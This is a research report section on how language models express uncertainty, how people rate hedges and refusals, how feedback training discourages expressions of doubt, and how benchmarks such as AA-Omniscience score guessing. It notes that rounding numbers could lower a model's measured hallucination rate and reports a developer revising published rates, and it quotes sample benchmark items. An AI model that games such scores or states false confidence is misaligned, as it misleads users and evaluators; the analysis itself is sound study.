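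Participants did not ignore hedges that appeared on about half of the answers. But the conditions were unusually favourable, because following the hedges was the only way to get a positive score and the researchers removed the worst-performing fifth of participants. Each answer also had at most one hedge, in its opening words, whereas a LoGU biography can contain six hedges among about twenty claims, and its readers may be looking for only one fact.

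Real hedges are also much less informative. In the tests by Sadi and colleagues, whether an answer was hedged predicted whether it was right with a discrimination of only 0.56, where 0.5 is chance. People who learn from experience should end up largely, and rightly, ignoring such hedges. *Learning to Trust* (2026) describes people learning in this way, adjusting both their general trust in an AI and the weight they gave to its stated confidence.

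Another experiment suggests that people distinguish useful confidence figures from useless ones. In it, 181 people each answered 60 multiple-choice exam questions, and most of them saw Mistral 7B's answers with a percentage for its confidence. People followed high-confidence answers more often than low-confidence ones when the percentages were informative, and mostly disregarded the percentages when they were random. But informative percentages did little to improve average accuracy and mainly helped the weakest participants. Each version of the experiment had only about 20 people, and they learned after every question whether they had been right, so some could judge the model without its percentages.

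Expressing too much doubt may still be a problem. In a study based on the word-guessing game Codenames, Xu found that a medium level of stated uncertainty led to more trust, more satisfaction and better play than a high or low level.

### What "probably" means to different people

Probability words don't have a fixed meaning the way percentages do. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) cites earlier research in which people interpreted the same probability words very differently, with marked gaps between experts and the public. Zhou and colleagues saw this most clearly with phrases that fall between certainty and doubt, where some participants relied on the answers and others didn't.

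Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, therefore describe each phrase by a range of readings instead of a single number. They use a beta distribution, a curve over the values from 0 to 1 with two parameters, α and β. The average reading is

m = α/(α + β),

and the spread, measured as a standard deviation, is

√(m(1 − m)/(α + β + 1)).

Suppose people's readings of two phrases follow beta distributions that both average 60%. For the first phrase, α is 57 and β is 38, so the standard deviation is 5 percentage points and most people take the phrase to mean between 55% and 65%. For the second, α is 3 and β is 2, so the standard deviation is 20 points, and readings of 40% and 80% are both common. A reader who acts on anything above 50% would act on a reading of 80% but not on one of 40%, so the first phrase is safer.

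The idea is sound, but the ratings in their lexicon of phrases come from language models, not people. One model wrote 20 sentences for each phrase by adding it to statements such as "The neighbour is home." Three small models then rated how confident each sentence sounded, three times each, giving up to 180 ratings per phrase. The spread of these ratings therefore reflects differences between sentences, models and repeated ratings, not how much human readers disagree.

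The average ratings are more trustworthy. The models' scores had a correlation of 0.85 with human ratings of the same sentences. The sentences come from *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025), for which a model wrote answers at five levels of confidence and people then rated them. But the three models' instructions included human ratings from the same work, so this wasn't an independent test. Human readers can also differ from a model more than this correlation suggests, as Band and colleagues' trained crowdworkers did.

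Yeh and colleagues use the lexicon to rewrite answers. They estimate how likely an answer is to be right, choose the five phrases whose ratings best match that estimate, and have a model reword the answer using those phrases as a guide. This reduced calibration error by up to 58%. The three models that had rated the phrases also judged how confident the new answers sounded, so the gain may be smaller for human readers.

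Models also don't always choose words that fit the probabilities. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues gave nine models, including GPT-5.4, sets of simulated predictions and seven phrases to choose from, ranging from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". The models usually chose the same phrase when they saw the same numbers again, but they sometimes chose a stronger phrase for a lower probability than for a higher one. They still did this when given the probability directly.

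### How people rate refusals

In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 people 18 questions on subjects such as health, law and finance. The responses were true answers, deliberately false answers or refusals. Participants saw zero, two or four refusals, depending on their group. Some refusals included a reason, either that the system had found too little information or that its information conflicted.

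On a five-point scale, average satisfaction was about 3.8 for true answers, 3.0 for false ones and 1.4 for refusals (calculated from the published differences). Participants rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones, but still found them more satisfying than refusals.

When the system refused two questions, giving a reason raised participants' satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91. With four refusals, satisfaction rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, which could be due to chance. Refusing also did not lead participants to rate the system's other answers as more accurate than those of a system that always answered.

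Yet the groups gave the system similar overall ratings regardless of how often it had refused. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, however, first-person hedges made people less willing to use the system. This doesn't show that people mind hedges more than refusals, because the hedges appeared in half of the answers and the refusals in at most 22%. The experiments also asked different questions, and neither had people choose between a hedge and a refusal.

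Low satisfaction is weak evidence against refusing. Nahar and colleagues left out obscure topics, so participants may reasonably have expected an answer to every question. People have less reason to expect one when they ask for a minor botanist's birth year. Participants also didn't have to act on what they read, whereas someone who puts a false answer in a report may later wish the system had refused.

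### Whether raters train models out of hedging

Ratings like these can affect how language models behave. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward model learns to predict which of two answers people would prefer, and the language model is trained to give answers that the reward model scores highly. If raters dislike expressions of doubt, the language model learns to leave them out even when it is uncertain.

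Zhou and colleagues studied language models from 2023 and earlier. In the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families, the versions trained only to predict text expressed doubt more often than certainty. After training on human feedback, the models expressed certainty more often than doubt. A version of GPT-3 that had learned from example replies but not from feedback still favoured doubt, which suggests that the feedback stage caused the change.

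They then tested a public reward model on the opening words of replies about capital cities. It gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, expressions of certainty 0.82 and expressions of doubt −1.86. A model trained to maximize these scores would quickly learn to avoid expressions of doubt such as "I think it's".

The preference data behind that reward model shows a much weaker bias. Expressions of doubt appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the preferred ones. With equal numbers of each, a text that expressed doubt was preferred about 47% of the time. A text that expressed certainty was preferred 48% of the time, so raters seem to have preferred plain statements to either. The comparison didn't account for whether the texts were correct. If writers hedge more when they are wrong, raters could have rejected some of the hedged texts for their errors.

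Nahar and colleagues argue that feedback could discourage refusals in the same way. In their example, a rater compares two replies to a question about Pennsylvania's capital in 1850, one that wrongly names State College and one that declines to answer. The rater may suspect that the first is wrong and still prefer it because it is concrete. Their argument is an inference from the satisfaction scores, since participants in their study rated answers one at a time and no model learned from the ratings.

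How raters judge hedging may depend largely on whether they know which claims are false. The graduates who rated LoGU's answers could see which claims were false, and they preferred moderate hedging to confident errors. Zhou and colleagues suggest warning raters about the bias against expressions of uncertainty and adding more well-hedged examples to the preference data.

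## What developers ask for and what their models do

Raters may discourage models from expressing doubt, but OpenAI and Anthropic both ask for it in writing. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) publicly describes how the company's models should behave. Its first edition, from May 2024, ranked five outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer.

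The ranking is sensible, but it isn't enough to determine the best response, because a model has to respond before it is clear whether its answer is right. The best choice depends on how much better each outcome is than the next. The table shows three sets of points that follow the ranking, with 0 for no answer. The last two columns give the choice with the highest expected score.

| Right, stated flatly | Right, hedged | Wrong, hedged | Wrong, stated flatly | Best choice when 30% sure | Best choice when 80% sure |
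|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.2 | −0.3 | State it (0.09) | State it (0.74) |
| 1 | 0.7 | −0.2 | −1 | Hedge (0.07) | State it (0.60) |
| 1 | 0.7 | −0.5 | −3 | Decline (0) | Hedge (0.46) |

In the second row, when a model is 30% sure, a hedge scores an average of 0.3 × 0.7 − 0.7 × 0.2, or 0.07 points, and a flat statement scores −0.40. If the two wrong outcomes lose 5 and 10 points instead, declining is the best choice even when the model is 80% sure. The same ranking of outcomes is therefore consistent with a model that guesses freely and with one that refuses nearly everything, depending on the points assigned.

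Ranking a hedged wrong answer below no answer assumes that some readers will act on the guess despite the hedge, as Kalai and colleagues fear.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses in training, lists calibration as part of honesty. Anthropic asks Claude to fit its confidence to the evidence, admit when it doesn't know, and convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. In this report's terms, the first is calibration and the last is faithfulness.

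The same document warns against too much caution. Its examples of bad behaviour include needlessly wishy-washy answers, useless caveats, and help that is watered down without explanation. These are mainly about excessive worry over harm, but the last would also apply to a biography that silently leaves out the model's less certain claims.

Under these rules, a model that is 80% sure of a birth year should sound 80% sure, and one that is 30% sure should make clear that the year is probably wrong. The rules leave the model to judge whether a 30% guess is worth the reader's time. So neither company has published a rule precise enough for an outsider to check an individual answer against it.

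### Six thousand questions and four grades

Outsiders can still measure how often a model guesses. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test made by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares language models. The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, the humanities and the sciences. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place.

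A program built on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative publications, then removed those that were ambiguous or too easy for leading models. The model being tested has no search tool. It is told to give only the answer and that, if it doesn't know, "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer".

A second model gives each reply one of four grades, which are correct, partly correct, incorrect and not attempted. For coal coke, where the reference answer is 24.8, "25" is partly correct. If c, p, i and a are the numbers of replies with each grade, in that order, the main score is

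net score = 100 × (c − i)/(c + p + i + a).

An error subtracts as many points as a right answer adds, so by the threshold rule a model should answer only when it is more than 50% sure. The instructions don't mention this penalty. A model that refused every question would score 0, enough for fourth place among the 36 models in the first round. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a later version might deduct only half a point per error, which would lower the threshold to one third.

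The test's best-known figure is its hallucination rate,

hallucination rate = i/(p + i + a).

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model failed to answer correctly. It measures how the model behaves when it doesn't have the answer, and readers can easily mistake it for the share of all answers that are wrong. In the first round, GPT-5 at high effort got 39% of the questions right and had a hallucination rate of 81%, so it answered about 49% of all the questions wrongly (0.81 × 61%).

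### The figures for autumn 2026

Artificial Analysis replaced the test in October 2026. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 1.1 has 3,000 questions and a different grading model. The company removed questions that had become too easy, so scores from the two versions aren't comparable.

The next table combines results from three dates. The figure for GPT-6.2 Astra comes from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The figures for Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 Argon and the high-effort setting of Gemini 4 Carbon come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). The rest come from the December standings in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Effort is the setting that controls how long a model reasons before it answers.

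| Model and effort | Date | Hallucination rate | Right, of all questions | Wrong, of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum | November | 59% | at most 77% | at least 13% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, maximum | December | about 57% | 79% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | October | 50% | at most 77% | at least 11% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | October | 11% | at most 68% | 3–11% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, medium | December | 4% | 45–66% | about 2% |
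| Gemini 4 Argon, high | October | 4% | at most 66% | 1–4% |

Only Fable's row uses a published accuracy, which was 79%. Subtracting its net score of 67 gives 12% of questions answered wrongly. The limits for the other models come from the December standings, where no model except Fable had an accuracy above 77% or a net score above 64. These limits depend on the assumption that the October rates still held in December. Carbon's lower limit of 45% comes from Voss (2026), *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, where Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate of any model that got at least 45% right.

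The last column shows that Fable gave a wrong answer to about one question in eight, even though its rate was 57%. The rate divides a model's wrong answers by all the questions it failed to answer correctly, so a model that knows a lot can have a high rate while giving few wrong answers. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model from the first round, had a rate of only 26%, but it got just 16% of the questions right and answered about 22% wrongly, nearly twice Fable's share. The questions differ between the two versions, but the arithmetic works the same way on any set.

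The Gemini models guess much less. Compared with Carbon at medium effort, Fable gave between 13 and 34 more right answers per hundred questions and about ten more wrong ones. Carbon is the better choice only for someone who considers a wrong answer at least 1.2 times as bad as a right answer is good, or 3.5 times if Carbon's accuracy is near the bottom of its range. A wrong answer about a drug dose easily meets that standard, but a wrong answer in a pub quiz may not.

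A model that knows very little can also have a low rate. LFM3-1.7B had the third-lowest rate in December, 8%, and is far smaller than the two Gemini models with lower rates.

A model's hallucination rate can also rise when it learns a fact and makes no new errors. This can lower its score in Artificial Analysis's overall ranking, where accuracy counts for 10% and 1 minus the hallucination rate for 5%. A model like Fable, with 79 right answers, 12 wrong ones and 9 refusals in a hundred, has a rate of 12/21, or 57%. If it learns the answer to one question that it used to decline, it has 80 right answers, 12 wrong ones and 8 refusals, and its rate rises to 12/20, or 60%. The combined contribution of accuracy and the hallucination rate to its score then falls from 10.04 points to 10.00.

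### More reasoning, more guessing

Carbon's two rows suggest that longer reasoning led to more guessing. The October and December figures could differ for other reasons, but the December standings also support this explanation. Carbon at high effort was not among the three lowest rates, so its rate must have been at least 8%, against 4% at medium effort. Perhaps longer reasoning leads a model to give answers it would otherwise have withheld. Or the model may answer more questions correctly, which would leave fewer failures to divide by and raise the rate even if the number of errors stayed the same.

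Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues found a similar effect of training in *AbstentionBench* (2025). They gave 20 models questions from 20 datasets, including questions with unknown answers, false premises or missing details. Training models to reason made them 24% worse on average at declining such questions, even in mathematics and science. A carefully written prompt reduced the problem but didn't remove it. Larger models were hardly better than small ones.

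In later work, Li and Gu found that Qwen3 can identify a missing detail in its written reasoning and still answer, which suggests why some of those refusals don't occur.

Newer models can reason and still hold back when they do not know an answer. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the hallucination rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, both at maximum effort, while accuracy rose slightly. Google's models changed even more. Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 88%, according to *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro*, and The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* puts its successor 38 points lower. Gemini 4 Argon then reached 4%. The older figures come from the first version of the test, so the size of the last drop is uncertain, but a change in the questions is unlikely to explain most of it.

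These falls don't rule out that the models lost some right answers by declining. Each new model probably knew more than the last, and the right answers it gained could have offset those it lost. Separating the two effects requires comparing a model's answers when it may decline with its answers when it is told to guess, as in the GPT-5-thinking-mini comparison, but Artificial Analysis runs each question only once, under one set of instructions.

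### The developers' own numbers

Developers also publish hallucination rates, and theirs are often far lower. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) compares archived copies of the launch post for GPT-6 Astra. Astra's hallucination rate was 4.2% in the early copies and 2% in a copy from about two hours after the announcement. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 12.2% to 9.4% at the same time. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers reflected its best estimate of how the available model performed.

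Artificial Analysis gave the same Astra model a rate of 51%. Both numbers can be correct. If a model answers 98 easy questions correctly and gets two wrong, it errs on 2% of all questions and on 100% of those it didn't answer correctly. Harder questions would widen the gap further. To compare two published rates, a reader has to know which questions each test used and what the errors were divided by.

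Even a well-defined rate does not show whether a model achieved it by knowing more, hedging, saying less or declining to answer. As with LoGU's biographies, counting the correct claims and hedges would help to distinguish these explanations.

### What a hedge earns

AA-Omniscience can't reward a hedge. One example in the grader's instructions uses the question of who first proposed the "fake barns" thought experiment, a well-known puzzle in the theory of knowledge. The right answer is Carl Ginet. In the sample reply, the model says it doesn't know who proposed it, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. The grader should mark this as not attempted, because the model said it didn't know.

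That reply would be quite useful to a reader because it narrows the search to two names, one of which is right. On the test, it gets the same grade as "I don't know" or a reply that names two wrong philosophers. Three of the five outcomes in OpenAI's ranking (a hedged right answer, a hedged wrong answer and no answer) therefore get the same grade.

Lighter hedges are probably graded like plain answers. The instructions have no example like "I think it was Carl Ginet", and a grader that compares names would most likely mark it correct. The request for "JUST the answer" also discourages such wording. A model that is 80% sure does best on this test by stating its answer, for an expected 0.6 points, and one that is 30% sure does best by declining. Neither scores higher for telling the reader how sure it is, though both companies' rules ask for that.

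Vaguer answers score no better. Answering "25" when the correct answer is 24.8 earns no points, but it isn't counted as an error. A developer could therefore lower a model's hallucination rate by training it to round its numbers.

HLE-Diamond, another test in the same ranking, has 1,000 very hard questions. Models are prompted for an explanation, an answer and a confidence score, but the score Artificial Analysis publishes counts only whether the answer is right. The same replies could also be used to measure how well calibrated each model is.

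Each of these questions has one short answer. The company also runs some tests on longer work, which raise the same problems as biographies. In its version of a legal benchmark by Harvey, a company that makes AI for lawyers, a model produces documents for 120 tasks, and judges check them against the source files. A task scores zero if the judges find one material hallucination. Like the strict rule in the preprint by Kalai and colleagues, this scoring favors leaving out anything doubtful.

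Other tests deduct points for omissions. GPT-6.2 Sol scored 14 points lower than its predecessor on a test of software questions because it was more likely to omit key facts. The score doesn't show whether the model left those facts out because it was uncertain about them or because it wrote a shorter answer. A line listing the details it was uncertain about would have helped a programmer see what to check.

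The published results also do not show whether a model declines as readily in one subject as in another. In the first round of AA-Omniscience, Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score in law, software and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and the sciences. A net score depends on both what a model knows and how readily it declines, so a model could do badly in health because it knows little medicine or because it guesses there but not in other fields. Reporting the hallucination rate for each field alongside the accuracy would help to distinguish these causes, and the test already produces the grades needed to calculate both.
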